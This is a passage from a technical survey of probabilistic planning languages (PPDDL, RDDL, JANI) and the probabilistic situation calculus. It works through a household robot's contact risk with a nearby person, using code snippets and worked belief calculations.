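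Earlier, a robot that started at distance 3 and stopped at distance 1 hit the person with probability 0.09. Now that the person moves, the probability of contact within the first two steps rises to about 0.136. Staying at distance 3 for ten steps is no longer safe either, because the person walks into the robot with probability 0.0115, more than eleven times the owner's limit of one in a thousand. The owner now has to decide whether a collision that the person causes should count toward the limit.

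In PPDDL, the person's movement has to go into every action. The obvious way is to add another effect to "advance", which reduces the distance by 1 with probability 0.05 and records contact if the distance was 1 or less. This gives a wrong answer. Suppose that the distance is 2 and both the robot and the person move one cell. They collide, but PPDDL checks both conditions against the old distance of 2, so neither effect records contact. The author has to work out the combined movements by hand:

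```
(:action advance
  :precondition (> (distance) 0)
  :effect (probabilistic
    0.855 (and (decrease (distance) 1)
               (when (<= (distance) 1) (contact)))
    0.140 (and (decrease (distance) 2)
               (when (<= (distance) 2) (contact)))
    0.005 (and (decrease (distance) 3)
               (when (<= (distance) 3) (contact)))))
```

The 0.140 combines two cases: the robot slips and the person stands still (0.1 × 0.95), or the robot moves normally and the person steps forward (0.9 × 0.05). Backing up and waiting need their own lists, as does "creep", which takes two time steps and gives the person two chances to move. If the probability that the person steps forward is later measured as 0.07, the author has to recalculate every list.

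Forgetting one of them is worse. If "wait" lacks the extra effect, the person in the model freezes whenever the robot waits, and the planner will consider it perfectly safe to wait right next to someone. An RDDL author could also forget that people move, but the mistake would then affect every action and would be easier to spot in a test. (Whether PPDDL really cannot express such events compactly is disputed.)

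Intermediate fluents also handle effects with a shared cause, such as a slip that spills the tea:

```
spilled' = spilled | (advance ^ slip);
```

Distance and tea now depend on the same draw. A new `Bernoulli(0.1)` in the tea formula would repeat the error in the PPDDL model with a separate spill effect. *Fighting Wildfires* recommends intermediate fluents for shared draws but warns that few RDDL planners support them.

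### Rules on combinations of actions

Simultaneous actions can be dangerous in combination even if each one is harmless. Sanner and Taitler give the example of traffic lights. Suppose a junction has a north light and an east light, which must never both be green. Each light has an action that turns it green:

```
action-preconditions {
    north-to-green => ~east-green;
    east-to-green => ~north-green;
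    ~(north-to-green ^ east-to-green);
};
```

The first two rules could be ordinary PPDDL preconditions, because each restricts a single action according to the current state. However, they do not prevent a collision if both lights are red and the controller turns both green in the same step, since each action satisfies its own precondition. Only the third rule prevents this, and it does not fit naturally in either action's precondition because it concerns both actions together.

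A language that allows only one action at a time avoids the problem, but a controller for a whole city could then change only one light per step. Such global rules become necessary once actions can happen together, and Sanner's 2012 tutorial says that PPDDL could be extended with them too.

The same kind of rule is useful for a single robot. The Mars rover is not allowed to take a picture while it moves, and a household robot could have the rule `advance => ~swing-arm`. RDDL also has state invariants, which constrain states instead of actions.

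Software may not enforce these rules strictly. By default, pyRDDLGym, a Python framework that runs RDDL models, does not enforce action preconditions (Taitler, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2022, *pyRDDLGym*). If a planner breaks one, the framework prints a warning, replaces the action with its default value and continues. Users can switch on strict checking, which stops the simulation instead. Taitler and colleagues also expect modelers to handle illegal actions inside the formulas. For the junction, this means writing each light's formula so that the light stays red if both commands arrive together.

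### Noisy readings

PPDDL cannot hide the true distance from the planner. RDDL does so through observation fluents. The robot's range sensor, which is right with probability 0.8 and otherwise one cell too high or too low, looks like this:

```
reading = distance' + [if (Bernoulli(0.8)) then 0
                       else if (Bernoulli(0.5)) then 1
                       else -1];
```

In pyRDDLGym, declaring even one observation fluent hides all the state fluents, so the planner receives only the observations and the problem becomes a POMDP. If the robot knows its battery level exactly, the author has to add a second observation fluent that copies it.

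The formula uses `distance'`, the distance after the move, because pyRDDLGym defines observations over the new state. The robot therefore has no reading before its first action, so a cautious author might make it wait for one step at the start. pyRDDLGym also starts every run from the same initial state, so an author who wants to model uncertainty about where the person first stands would need an opening step that places the person at random. PPDDL allows probabilities in the initial state itself.

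Real range sensors sometimes fail completely. In Sanner's model, each reading has a 10% chance of being a random number between 0 and 10, unrelated to the true distance. Otherwise, it comes from a normal distribution around the true distance. A planner with this model can treat a single implausible reading as a fault, but with the normal distribution alone it would have to take the reading as strong evidence that the person had moved.

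### Competitions and planners

RDDL replaced PPDDL in the probabilistic track of the International Planning Competition in 2011, and the track used it again in 2014, 2018 and 2023. ICAPS (2011), the planning conference that hosts the competition, attributed the switch to RDDL's templates, which can express more than PPDDL's. Once grounded, however, the two languages are equally expressive on problems with only true-or-false fluents. Because most planners work on grounded models, the organisers translated the RDDL problems into PPDDL and other formats, which let older planners enter.

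The 2011 competition had eight domains with ten problems each, and planners attempted each problem 30 times. PROST, which searches by simulating possible futures, won the track for fully observed problems and won again in 2014. POMDPX won the track with unreliable observations. The score was the average total reward, so a rare disaster affected it only by lowering that average.

According to the International Planning Competition's *Probabilistic and Reinforcement Learning Track* (2023), all earlier competitions used only discrete problems. The 2023 edition moved to continuous and mixed discrete-continuous problems, such as controlling drones and racing cars, and ran them in pyRDDLGym. It attracted 29 registrations, but only one team made a final submission that the organisers could evaluate, a planner called DiSProD. Writing such models in RDDL was by then much easier than building a general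 planner for them.

*Lifted Forward Planning in Relational Factored Markov Decision Processes with Concurrent Actions* (Marwitz, Braun and colleagues, 2025) presents a "lifted" planner for simultaneous actions, which reasons about groups of interchangeable objects without grounding each one. *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026), a framework for robot task planning, cites RDDL and PROST. PDDL remains in use alongside RDDL, and the numeric tracks of the International Planning Competition (2026) use a subset of PDDL 2.1.

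pyRDDLGym has also extended the language. Authors can now add termination conditions that end a run early, and a formula can call an outside Python function, which might contain a detailed simulation of the robot's brakes. This is convenient but gives up part of RDDL's advantage. Sanner and Taitler recommend RDDL over a simulator written in C++ because software can translate an RDDL model into other forms and analyse it. It cannot do the same with the inside of an arbitrary function.

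The framework comes with several planners, including PROST for discrete problems, GurobiPlan, which uses mathematical optimisation, and JaxPlan, which follows gradients to improve a plan step by step. The model JaxPlan works on can differ slightly from the one the author wrote, because gradients require smooth functions and a condition such as `distance > 0` jumps from false to true. Taitler and colleagues replace a > b with a smooth curve, 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)/τ)), where τ controls how gradual the change is. A robot one cell from the person satisfies `distance > 0` only to degree 0.73 with τ = 1, but to degree 0.99995 with τ = 0.1. A small τ keeps the boundary between contact and no contact sharp, but it also makes the curve nearly flat everywhere else, which leaves the planner little gradient to follow.

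## Noisy actions and sensors in the situation calculus

An RDDL author can describe an unreliable range sensor with an observation fluent, but RDDL has no expression for what the robot should believe after a reading, so the planner has to work that out. The situation calculus, which McCarthy and Hayes presented in 1969, is a logical language for reasoning about actions. Later researchers extended it so that an author can write formulas about the robot's beliefs, such as "after one more advance, the degree of belief in contact is below 0.001".

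McCarthy and Hayes had doubts about attaching probabilities to everything in the situation calculus. *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (Belle and Levesque, 2018) quotes two of their objections: it is unclear how to attach a probability to a statement containing "all" or "some", and people do not ordinarily know the probabilities. Thirty years passed before Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque published the probabilistic extension that later work builds on, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (1999).

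### Histories and successor-state axioms

In the situation calculus, a situation is a history, meaning the sequence of actions so far. S₀ is the initial situation, before any action, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. If a robot picks up a book, goes to the sofa and puts the book down, the result is

do(put-down(book), do(go(sofa), do(pick-up(book), S₀)))

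which reads from the inside out. Two situations can agree on every fluent and still differ, because the robot got there in different ways.

Fluents take a situation as their last argument, so Broken(x, s) means that *x* is broken in situation *s*. Preconditions use the predicate Poss(a, s), which is true if action *a* is possible in *s*. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, a robot can pick up an object exactly when it is holding nothing, it is next to the object, and the object is not heavy.

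Suppose that three kinds of action affect whether something is broken. Dropping a fragile object breaks it, exploding a bomb breaks whatever is next to the bomb, and repairing an object mends it. In 1991 Ray Reiter showed how to combine such facts into one formula for each fluent, called a successor-state axiom. For any possible action *a*:

```
Broken(x, do(a, s))  ≡
      [∃r. a = drop(r, x)  ∧  Fragile(x, s)]
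   ∨  [∃b. a = explode(b)  ∧  NextTo(b, x, s)]
   ∨  [Broken(x, s)  ∧  ¬∃r. a = repair(r, x)]
```

In words, *x* is broken after an action if the action was some robot *r* dropping *x* while *x* was fragile, if the action was a bomb exploding next to *x*, or if *x* was already broken and the action was not a repair.

The third line solves the frame problem for this fluent. Because *a* stands for any action, the axiom covers painting the object, walking past it and any action added to the model later. The model needs one such axiom per fluent, however many actions there are. Like an RDDL formula, a successor-state axiom collects everything that can change one fluent. It is correct only if the author has listed every cause. Reiter's method also excludes state constraints, which are separate laws that link fluents to each other, because they can imply further, unlisted effects.

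### One noisy action, many exact ones

In the situation calculus, each action leads to exactly one new situation, so Bacchus and colleagues treat a noisy action as a choice among deterministic actions. In the action advance(x, y), *x* is the distance the robot chooses to try to move, and *y* is the distance it actually moves, which depends on chance. For the robot approaching a person, a normal advance is advance(1, 1) and a slip is advance(1, 2).

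The successor-state axiom for distance uses only *y*:

```
distance(do(a, s)) = distance(s) − y   if a = advance(x, y)
                     distance(s)       if a is any other action
```

Each exact action still has a single result, so Reiter's solution to the frame problem carries over without changes.

The robot cannot see *y*. An axiom expresses this using the predicate OI(a, a′, s), short for "observationally indistinguishable", which is true if the robot cannot tell *a* from *a′*. The axiom makes any two advance actions with the same *x* indistinguishable. A robot that tries to move 3 metres can't tell whether it moved 2.8 or 3.2 metres.

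Sensing works the same way, but the arguments have different roles. In sense(x, y), *x* is the reading and *y* is the true value. The robot sees *x* but not *y*, and it chooses neither.

An author who has no probabilities can stop here and give only limits on the errors, such as |x − y| ≤ *b*. The robot then knows its position to within *b* after one move from a known place, and to within 2*b* after two. But repeated measurement adds little under such a model. If a sensor can be off by up to 2 units and several readings range from 2.8 to 3.1, the robot knows only that the true value lies between 1.1 and 4.8, and a hundred more readings of 3 would not narrow this range.

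### Likelihoods, weights and beliefs

To do better, the author adds a likelihood function ℓ(a, s), which gives the probability that *a* is the one that occurs among the actions the robot cannot tell apart. For our robot, ℓ(advance(1, 1), s) = 0.9 and ℓ(advance(1, 2), s) = 0.1.

The likelihood can depend on the situation. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a robot whose movement error follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 2.4 on a slippery floor and 0.5 elsewhere. The chance of overshooting by more than one unit is then about 34% on the slippery floor and 2% elsewhere.

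The robot's uncertainty is a set of weighted situations. The fluent p(s′, s) is the weight that the robot gives to being in situation *s′* when it is really in *s*. The author specifies the weights at the start, and a successor-state axiom updates them. If the real action is *a*, then for each situation *s′* that the robot considered possible and each action *a′* that it cannot tell from *a*:

p(do(a′, s′), do(a, s)) = p(s′, s) × ℓ(a′, s′)

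If *a′* was impossible in *s′*, the new weight is 0. The degree of belief in a statement φ is the weight of the situations where φ is true, divided by the total weight:

Bel(φ, s) = Σ p(s′, s) over situations s′ where φ holds ÷ Σ p(s′, s) over all s′

The same rule covers sensors and movements. A sensor reading reduces the weights of situations that fit it poorly, and a noisy movement splits each situation into several. If the model of a single sensor is accurate and the sensor's readings depend only on the quantity it measures, the rule gives the same results as Bayes' rule.

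It also covers actions with a list of possible outcomes, as in PPDDL. In another example by Bacchus and colleagues, a fragile object breaks with probability 0.8 when the robot drops it. If the robot's degree of belief that the object is fragile is 0.5 before the drop, its degree of belief that the object is broken is 0.4 afterward.

### The approach, with a sensor

Suppose the robot does not know whether the person is 2 or 3 cells away and gives each distance a weight of 0.5. An advance causes contact only if the distance is 2 and the robot slips, so the degree of belief in contact is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

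The robot looks first, and its range sensor reads 3. The sensor is right with probability 0.8, and one cell too high with probability 0.1. The weight for distance 3 becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the weight for distance 2 becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The degree of belief in distance 3 is therefore 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) = 0.889.

If the robot then advances, each of the two situations splits in two:

| Distance before | Weight after the reading | Moves one cell | Moves two cells |
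|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.360 (distance 2) | 0.040 (distance 1) |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.045 (distance 1) | 0.005 (contact) |

The degree of belief in contact is 0.005 / 0.45 = 0.011. This is less than a quarter of its value without the reading, but still eleven times the owner's limit of one in a thousand.

A second reading of 3, independent of the first, multiplies the weights by 0.8 and 0.1 again. The degree of belief in distance 2 falls to 0.01 / 0.65 = 0.0154, and the risk of contact falls to 0.0015, which is still too high. A third reading of 3 lowers the risk to about 0.0002, so the robot has to take three readings before it can advance once safely enough according to its model.

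Moving has the opposite effect, so a robot that moves without taking readings gradually loses track of where it is. In a longer example, Bacchus and colleagues follow a robot that has taken several readings and believes to degree 0.62 that it is at position 11. It tries to move one unit forward and then one unit back, and each move can be off by one unit. Its belief that it is at position 11 drops to 0.33. One more reading of 11 raises it to 0.58.

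Bacchus and colleagues also distinguish having zero belief in a proposition from knowing that it is false. Suppose a sensor's likelihood function assigns zero probability to errors of more than one unit, but its precondition allows errors of up to two. After a reading of 11, the robot's degree of belief in position 9 is zero, yet it does not *know* that it is not at 9. A safety engineer could use this distinction to separate errors the hardware cannot make from errors that never came up in testing.

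### What a reading says about the conditions

A reading can also carry information about things the sensor does not measure. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a room that may or may not contain a book and a light that may or may not be on, with all four combinations equally likely. The robot can detect the book only if the light is on, so if it sees the book, its degree of belief that the light is on should rise to 1. Carelessly applying Bayes' rule by conditioning on the book being in the room would leave that belief at 1/2, because books are just as common in dark rooms. The update rule automatically conditions on the robot seeing the book, which has a likelihood of 0 in situations where the light is off.

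The case where the robot sees nothing matters more for safety. If the book is replaced with a person, and the camera reports "nothing detected" for both an empty room and a dark one, that reading leaves three of the four combinations: light and no person, dark and no person, dark and a person. The robot should still believe to degree 1/3 that someone is there, but that belief would be zero if it treated "nothing detected" as "no person".

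The floor under our robot can play the same part as the light. Return to the floor that is wet with probability 0.2, where the robot slips half the time if the floor is wet and never if it is dry. The robot starts at a known distance of 5, advances, and reads 3. There are three possibilities:

- the floor is wet and the robot slipped to distance 3: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08
- the floor is wet, the robot did not slip, and the reading is too low: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01
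- the floor is dry and the reading is too low: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

Although the sensor was pointing at the person, its reading raises the robot's degree of belief that the floor is wet from 0.2 to 0.09 / 0.17 = 0.53. The probability that the next advance slips therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.26.

### Readings that share an error

The calculation with three readings assumed that each reading's error was independent of the others, but many real errors are not. A sensor mounted slightly crooked, for example, will be wrong in the same way every time.

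A hidden fluent, `offset`, can represent the sensor's constant error. It is 0 with probability 0.8, +1 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.1. No action changes it, so its successor-state axiom keeps the old value. The likelihood of a reading is 1 if it equals the distance plus the offset, and 0 otherwise.

| Distance | Offset | Initial weight | After one reading of 3 | After two readings of 3 |
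|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The first reading has the same effect as before, giving a contact risk of 0.011. The second reading has no effect, because it had probability 1 in both remaining situations. The risk stays at 0.011 however many more readings the robot takes with this sensor. If a second sensor with an independent offset also read 3, the risk would fall to 0.0015.

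Both models give any single reading the same error rates, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so an engineer who tested a batch of sensors by taking one reading from each could not tell the models apart. The modeler has to decide whether errors persist, and a wrong guess makes the robot overconfident by a factor of seven after two readings and more than fifty after three.

Most sensors probably lie in between. Because a situation is a complete history, a likelihood axiom can refer to earlier readings. Bacchus and colleagues mention this as a way to model a sensor with hysteresis, whose output lags. Suppose that each reading after the first copies the previous one half the time and is a fresh measurement otherwise. A second reading of 3 then lowers the risk only to 0.0071, and the robot needs seven readings of 3 to bring it below 0.001.

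Belle and Levesque use a hidden condition to model a sensor that gets worse in the cold. The variance of its error is 1 when the room temperature is zero or above, and 16 when it is below zero. If the robot is unsure of the temperature, readings that vary widely make it more confident that the room is cold.

### When the numbers are missing

McCarthy and Hayes's second objection was that people often do not have the probabilities. Even so, a POMDP normally requires a complete initial distribution. In the situation calculus, the initial beliefs are logical sentences, so they can be incomplete. Belle and Levesque give the example of a robot whose distance from a wall is uniformly distributed either on {2, 3} or on {1, 2, …, 10}, and the model leaves open which.

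For the robot and the person, the first distribution gives a contact risk of 0.05 for one advance. The second gives 0.11, because an advance from distance 1 always causes contact and an advance from distance 2 causes it one time in ten. The axioms imply that the risk is one of these two numbers. The owner can conclude that it is at most 0.11 and that the robot must not advance yet, without inventing a probability for each distribution.

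### Continuous distances

Bacchus and colleagues define belief by adding up weights, so their definition works only for discrete values. Real distances are continuous, so each exact distance has a probability of zero. To use a normal distribution, they have to round positions to a fixed precision.

Switching from sums to integrals is difficult because there is no natural way to integrate over histories. In *Reasoning about Continuous Uncertainty in the Situation Calculus* (2013), Belle and Levesque instead integrate over the initial values of the fluents, assuming exactly one initial situation for each combination of values. For each initial situation, their definition runs the known sequence of actions forward, checks whether the statement is true at the end, and includes that situation's density in the integral if it is.

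The integral must be taken over starting distances because different histories can end at the same distance. For example, a robot that moves 4 units towards a wall, stopping if it hits it, ends at distance 0 whether it started 3 or 4 units away. An integral over final distances would have to count that point more than once.

Merging also matters for safety because it can give contact with the wall a positive probability. Suppose the robot's initial distance from the wall is uniformly distributed between 2 and 12, so the probability that it is exactly at the wall is zero. After the robot moves 4 units toward the wall, that probability is 0.2, because every starting distance from 2 to 4 ends in contact. The remaining probability is spread over distances up to 8, with density 0.1. If the robot then backs up 4 units, it is exactly 4 units from the wall with probability 0.2. If it had backed up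 first and then moved forward, that probability would be zero. All of this follows from the axiom that the robot stops at the wall, so the modeler does not have to specify it separately.

The 2013 version could mix continuous and discrete fluents, but it required continuous sensor readings and exact movements. The 2018 version by Belle and Levesque adds noisy movements, as well as sensors with only a few possible readings, such as one that reports just "close" or "far". In one example, a robot starts between 10 and 12 units from a wall and tries to move 2 units away, with an error whose variance is 1. Its degree of belief that it ends up at least 11 units away is about 0.95, whereas it would be certain of this if the movement were exact.

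### Computing beliefs: PREGO and regression

Belle and Levesque, in *PREGO*, turned this theory into a program. The user describes a domain and gives a list of actions and readings, and PREGO computes the degree of belief in any statement afterwards. The following model, in PREGO's notation, describes a robot 2 to 4 metres from a person on a floor that may be wet:

```
(define-fluents dist wet)
(define-ini-p-expr
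  '(* (UNIFORM dist 2 4) (DISCRETE wet #t .2 #f .8)))
(define-ss-exprs dist
  (advance x y) `(- dist ,y))
(define-alts
  (advance x y) (lambda (z) `(advance ,x ,z)))
(define-l-exprs
  (advance x y) `(GAUSSIAN ,y ,x (if wet 0.25 0.01))
  (sonar z)     `(GAUSSIAN ,z dist 0.04))
```

The five blocks contain the fluents, the initial density, the successor-state expressions, the alternatives that the robot cannot tell apart, and the likelihoods. (The backquotes and commas are punctuation for inserting an action's arguments.) The movement error has a variance of 0.25 on a wet floor and 0.01 on a dry one. A user could then ask for the degree of belief in contact after a sonar reading of 2.5 metres and an attempt to move 2 metres:

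```
(eval-bel (<= dist 0) ((sonar 2.5) (advance 2 2)))
```

The risk should be about 0.04, even though the robot is expected to stop half a metre short of the person. More than four fifths of that risk comes from the one-in-five chance that the floor is wet.

PREGO finds such answers by regression, working backwards from a question about the future to a question about the start. It replaces each fluent with the right-hand side of its successor-state axiom, one action at a time. For example, "the distance is at most 0 after a move of *y*" becomes "the distance minus *y* is at most 0 before the move". When no actions are left, the answer is a ratio of two integrals over the initial values of the fluents and the unknown outcome of each noisy action. PREGO estimates these integrals by random sampling. At that stage, it doesn't need the logical theorem proving that made earlier versions of the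 theory hard to run.

Regression takes more computation as the history grows, because every noisy movement adds another unknown to the integral. It also has to start again from the beginning for each new question. A robot that has been working all morning would have to reason about every movement it has made in that time.

### Progression and belief programs

The alternative is progression, which updates the robot's description of the world after each action and then forgets the past. Belle and Lakemeyer (2011) work this out for noisy actions in *A Semantical Account of Progression in the Presence of Uncertainty*. In their example, a robot believes that a wall is 4 metres away with probability 0.3 and 5 metres away with probability 0.7. The action "move" takes it one metre closer with probability 0.2 and otherwise does nothing. Afterwards the probabilities are 0.06 for 3 metres, 0.38 for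 4 and 0.56 for 5. The 0.38 combines the history in which the robot started at 4 metres and stayed there with the history in which it started at 5 and moved, and after progression the robot no longer distinguishes the two.

Doing this is much harder for arbitrary logical statements than for a short list of probabilities. Belle and Lakemeyer could not prove that a suitable updated set of beliefs always exists. They give a method for a practical special case in which the robot has complete information about whatever determines how the relevant fluents change. They leave sensors for later work.

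Progression discards the history, which also affects how an author should model a faulty sensor. A likelihood axiom that refers to the previous reading needs that history. The `offset` fluent is part of the current state, so progression keeps it.

A robot also needs a program for acting on its beliefs. GOLOG, a programming language based on the situation calculus, has sequences, loops and tests, but its tests check whether a fact is true. In 2015 Belle and Levesque presented ALLEGRO, a version of GOLOG whose tests refer to degrees of belief. An ALLEGRO program can make a robot keep reading its sonar until it is confident of its distance, and only then move. The interpreter uses a form of progression that represents the robot's current beliefs as weighted sample states. Researchers call such programs belief programs. Tests on degrees of belief are a natural way to express rules such as "advance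 only if contact is unlikely enough".

Such a test does not guarantee that the whole program is safe, because a loop may pass it many times. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) defines a logic for stating what a belief program should achieve over time and with what probability. It proves that no algorithm can check such properties for all belief programs and identifies restricted classes for which one can. *Verifying Belief-based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) then adapts a technique for solving MDPs and POMDPs into a verification algorithm, which uses one formula to handle a group of states together instead of listing them one by one.

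In *Abstracting Noisy Robot Programs*, Hofmann and Belle (2023) replace a detailed model of noisy movements and sensors with a simpler one, which may have no noise at all. A detailed program might have the robot move, check its sonar and correct its position until it is confident that it has arrived. In the simpler model this is a single action, "go to the wall". Hofmann and Belle define when the two models match, so that a program written for the simple one can be translated into the detailed one and run. This makes programs easier to read and lets ordinary planners work on them. But the translation preserves nothing about fluents that the simple model leaves out, which could include the distance to a person.

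### The criticism from robotics

Belle and Levesque report that critics often find this field's theories too far removed from the continuous noise of real sensors and motors. Many of the field's programs could handle only true-or-false facts, or assumed that anything not known to be true was false. A roboticist could reasonably ask what a logic of histories adds to the filters robots already use.

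The standard filters are special cases of the theory. For example, Bacchus and colleagues show that their update rule gives the same results as a Kalman filter, the usual method for tracking a position from noisy data, if all the errors are normally distributed and the movements simply add to the position. Each movement adds its variance to that of the robot's position, and each sensor reading reduces the total. If the position has variance 1 and a movement adds 1, the variance becomes 2. A reading from a sensor with variance 2 then reduces it to (2 × 2) / (2 + 2) = 1. The theory can also handle cases that a Kalman filter cannot, including a robot that stops at a wall, a floor that may be wet and a choice between two initial distributions.

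Bacchus and colleagues also mention a mail-delivery program written in GOLOG that ran on two different robots. GOLOG had no probabilities at that time, so the example supports the claim that logical programs can control robots but provides little evidence about handling noise.

These replies address the complaint about what the theory can represent better than the complaint about using it in practice. Belle and Levesque say that they aim for a general framework and are not concerned with efficiency. Their definition assumes a fixed list of fluents, which is awkward in a building where people come and go. PREGO evaluates a sequence of actions it is given, so it can check a planned approach to a person but cannot find a safer one.

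Random sampling is also poorly suited to estimating the risk of rare accidents. If a program estimates a contact risk of 0.001 by counting how many samples end in contact, it needs about 100,000 samples to get within roughly 10% of the true value. With 1,000 samples, there is more than a one-in-three chance that none will end in contact and the program will report a risk of zero.

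## Comparing what languages can express, and at what cost

People often call one planning language "more expressive" than another, but they can mean three different things. The language may have wider coverage, so it can describe processes that the other cannot describe at any length. It may be more concise, describing the same processes in far less space. Or people may find it easier to write correct models in it. Narrower coverage can make a safety rule impossible to state. A less concise language can still state the rule, but the rule will be much longer, and a language that is harder to use makes mistakes more likely.

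In the running example, RDDL can hide the range sensor's true distance from the planner, but PPDDL cannot. RDDL can also express normally distributed errors, which PPDDL cannot do because its effects can list only finitely many outcomes.

There is no theorem about how easy a language is to write in, and the examples are mixed. RDDL made it easier to add a moving person to a model. But *Fighting Wildfires*, although written to promote RDDL, says that PPDDL is more compact and convenient for some domains, such as a version of the flat-tyre problem called Triangle Tireworld.

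### Measuring conciseness

*On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (Nebel, 2000) defines conciseness precisely for planning languages without probabilities. A compilation scheme translates models from one language into another. The result may be at most polynomially larger than the original, and the scheme must translate the actions without using the initial state or the goal. If it used them, it could solve the problem first and output a trivial problem with the same answer, which would make all planning languages equally expressive. The translation may take any amount of time. Besides model size, the comparison considers how much longer the plans become.

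Dennett's wagon illustrates Nebel's main result. Suppose the room contains ten objects, any of which may be on the wagon. With conditional effects, one action moves the wagon and whatever is on it. Without them, an author could write a separate action for each possible load, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 actions. Or the author could split the move into small steps, with one action to start, a choice of two for each object in turn (carry it along or leave it), and one to finish. This takes only 22 actions, but each move takes 12 steps, and the number of steps grows with the number of objects.

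Nebel proved that a compilation scheme can remove conditional effects if plans may grow polynomially, but not if they may grow only linearly.

The small steps also create states that the original model does not have. Halfway through the move, the battery may be outside while the bomb is still in the room, which is R1's goal. The translator has to require that every move be finished, because otherwise a plan could stop there and count as a success.

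### Can PPDDL describe a wildfire?

Younes and colleagues hold that grounded PPDDL is equivalent to DBNs for representing planning problems. RDDL formulas also define a DBN. Yet Sanner presents the wildfire domain as a simple problem that PPDDL cannot model, and *Fighting Wildfires* repeats the claim. These positions would contradict each other if both were about which problems PPDDL can represent at all.

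Sanner gives two reasons. A PPDDL author would have to list every combination of simultaneous actions, and PPDDL allows only one independent event to affect a fluent, whereas fire spreads to each cell independently. The second restriction does cause trouble for the robot and the person, since both of their movements affect whether there is contact. In the wildfire, however, each cell has its own `burning` fluent and needs only one random draw. PPDDL treats separate probabilistic effects as independent, so an author could write:

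```
(forall (?c - cell)
  (when (and (not (burning ?c)) (not (out-of-fuel ?c))
             <exactly one neighbour of ?c is burning>)
        (probabilistic 0.029 (burning ?c))))
```

The words in angle brackets stand for a longer condition, which PPDDL can express with "there is" and "for all". The author has to write one such clause for each possible number of burning neighbours and work out its probability by hand from the RDDL formula. A less skilful author, or a program that grounds the model in the simplest way, would write one entry for each pattern of burning neighbours. The table counts the probability entries for one ordinary cell that has fuel and isn't burning.

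| How the model gives the chance of ignition | Entries for n neighbours | Entries for 8 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| RDDL formula | 1 | 1 |
| PPDDL, one clause per number of burning neighbours | n + 1 | 9 |
| PPDDL or a DBN table, one entry per pattern | 2ⁿ | 256 |

On a 10 × 10 grid, the last method needs 17,440 entries. Because the fire spreads whatever the emergency manager does, each of the roughly 200 ground actions needs its own copy of these entries, about 3.5 million in total. The author can avoid the copies by adding a "fire spreads" action that alternates with the manager's actions, which doubles the length of the plan. Simultaneous actions can be represented similarly, with the manager giving several orders before each "fire spreads" action.

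PPDDL can therefore express the wildfire example, apart from rounding the probabilities. Sanner's slides list an RDDL-to-PPDDL translator like the one the 2011 competition's organisers used. The equivalence claim is about what the languages can express, while the wildfire example shows that RDDL is more concise and easier to use. A DBN with full tables is no more concise than PPDDL here, so RDDL's conciseness comes from its formulas and templates.

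### Translating between PPDDL and JANI

Probabilistic model checking also has languages for actions and chance. A probabilistic model checker computes how likely a formal model is to satisfy a requirement, such as never entering a failure state. In *JANI*, Budde, Dehnert and colleagues propose a common file format for these checkers. A JANI model is a network of automata that run side by side. Each automaton has locations connected by edges. An edge has a guard, which is a condition for using it, and one or more destinations, each with a probability. In a JANI model of the approaching robot, "advance" would be an edge with the guard "distance above 0" and two destinations. One would have probability 0.9 and subtract 1 from the distance, and the other would have probability 0.1 and subtract 2.

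*Bridging the Gap Between Probabilistic Model Checking and Probabilistic Planning* (Klauck, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) presents translators between JANI and PPDDL in both directions. The JANI-to-PPDDL translator turns edges into actions, guards into preconditions and destinations into outcomes. Numbers are harder to translate because the PPDDL planners that compute the best possible probabilities do not support numeric fluents. The translator therefore turns each value of a variable into a separate fact and writes out arithmetic as a lookup table, with entries such as `(sum n1 n2 n3)` for 1 + 2 = 3. Addition needs 10 entries for a distance between 0 and 3, and 5,151 for one between 0 and 100.

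The translator accepts only part of JANI. It excludes clocks, continuous variables, models with several possible initial states, and edges that several automata must take at the same moment. These edges would need a PPDDL action for every combination. The translator also handles only queries about the highest achievable probability of eventually reaching some condition. The same translation could be used to find the lowest achievable probability of contact, but only with a planner that can minimise.

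In the other direction, the software has to ground the PPDDL model first, because JANI has no action templates. For the planning competition problems, grounding made the JANI files orders of magnitude larger than the originals. To handle conditional effects, one automaton draws the random outcome, and then a separate automaton for each conditional effect checks its condition. These checks happen simultaneously, so a change made by one effect cannot alter whether another applies. Both translations preserve the probability of success for every policy, although they may add states.

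Klauck and colleagues used these translators to run three model checkers and two planners on the same 434 problems from 22 domains. Each field's tools did better overall on problems from their own field, with exceptions in individual domains. Model-checking problems often consist of many similar components, which model checkers can store very compactly. These problems also use a lot of arithmetic, which the planners have to expand into facts. In one model-checking domain, Rabin, the planning software ran out of memory during grounding on every instance. Two languages can therefore describe the same process but differ greatly in which problems the available tools can solve.

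The probabilities these tools report can also be far from the true values. In the experiments, every tool stopped once its estimates were changing by no more than one in a million, which doesn't guarantee that the final error is that small. Suppose a robot waits beside a person. In each step, contact occurs with probability one in ten million, the person leaves for good with the same probability, and otherwise nothing changes. The probability of eventual contact is therefore 1/2. Value iteration, the standard method, starts with an estimate of 0 and repeatedly updates it from the possible next states. Its first update raises the estimate to only 0.0000001, a small enough change for it to stop. Some model checkers can compute exact results, which a safety case should use where possible.

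### The case for automata networks

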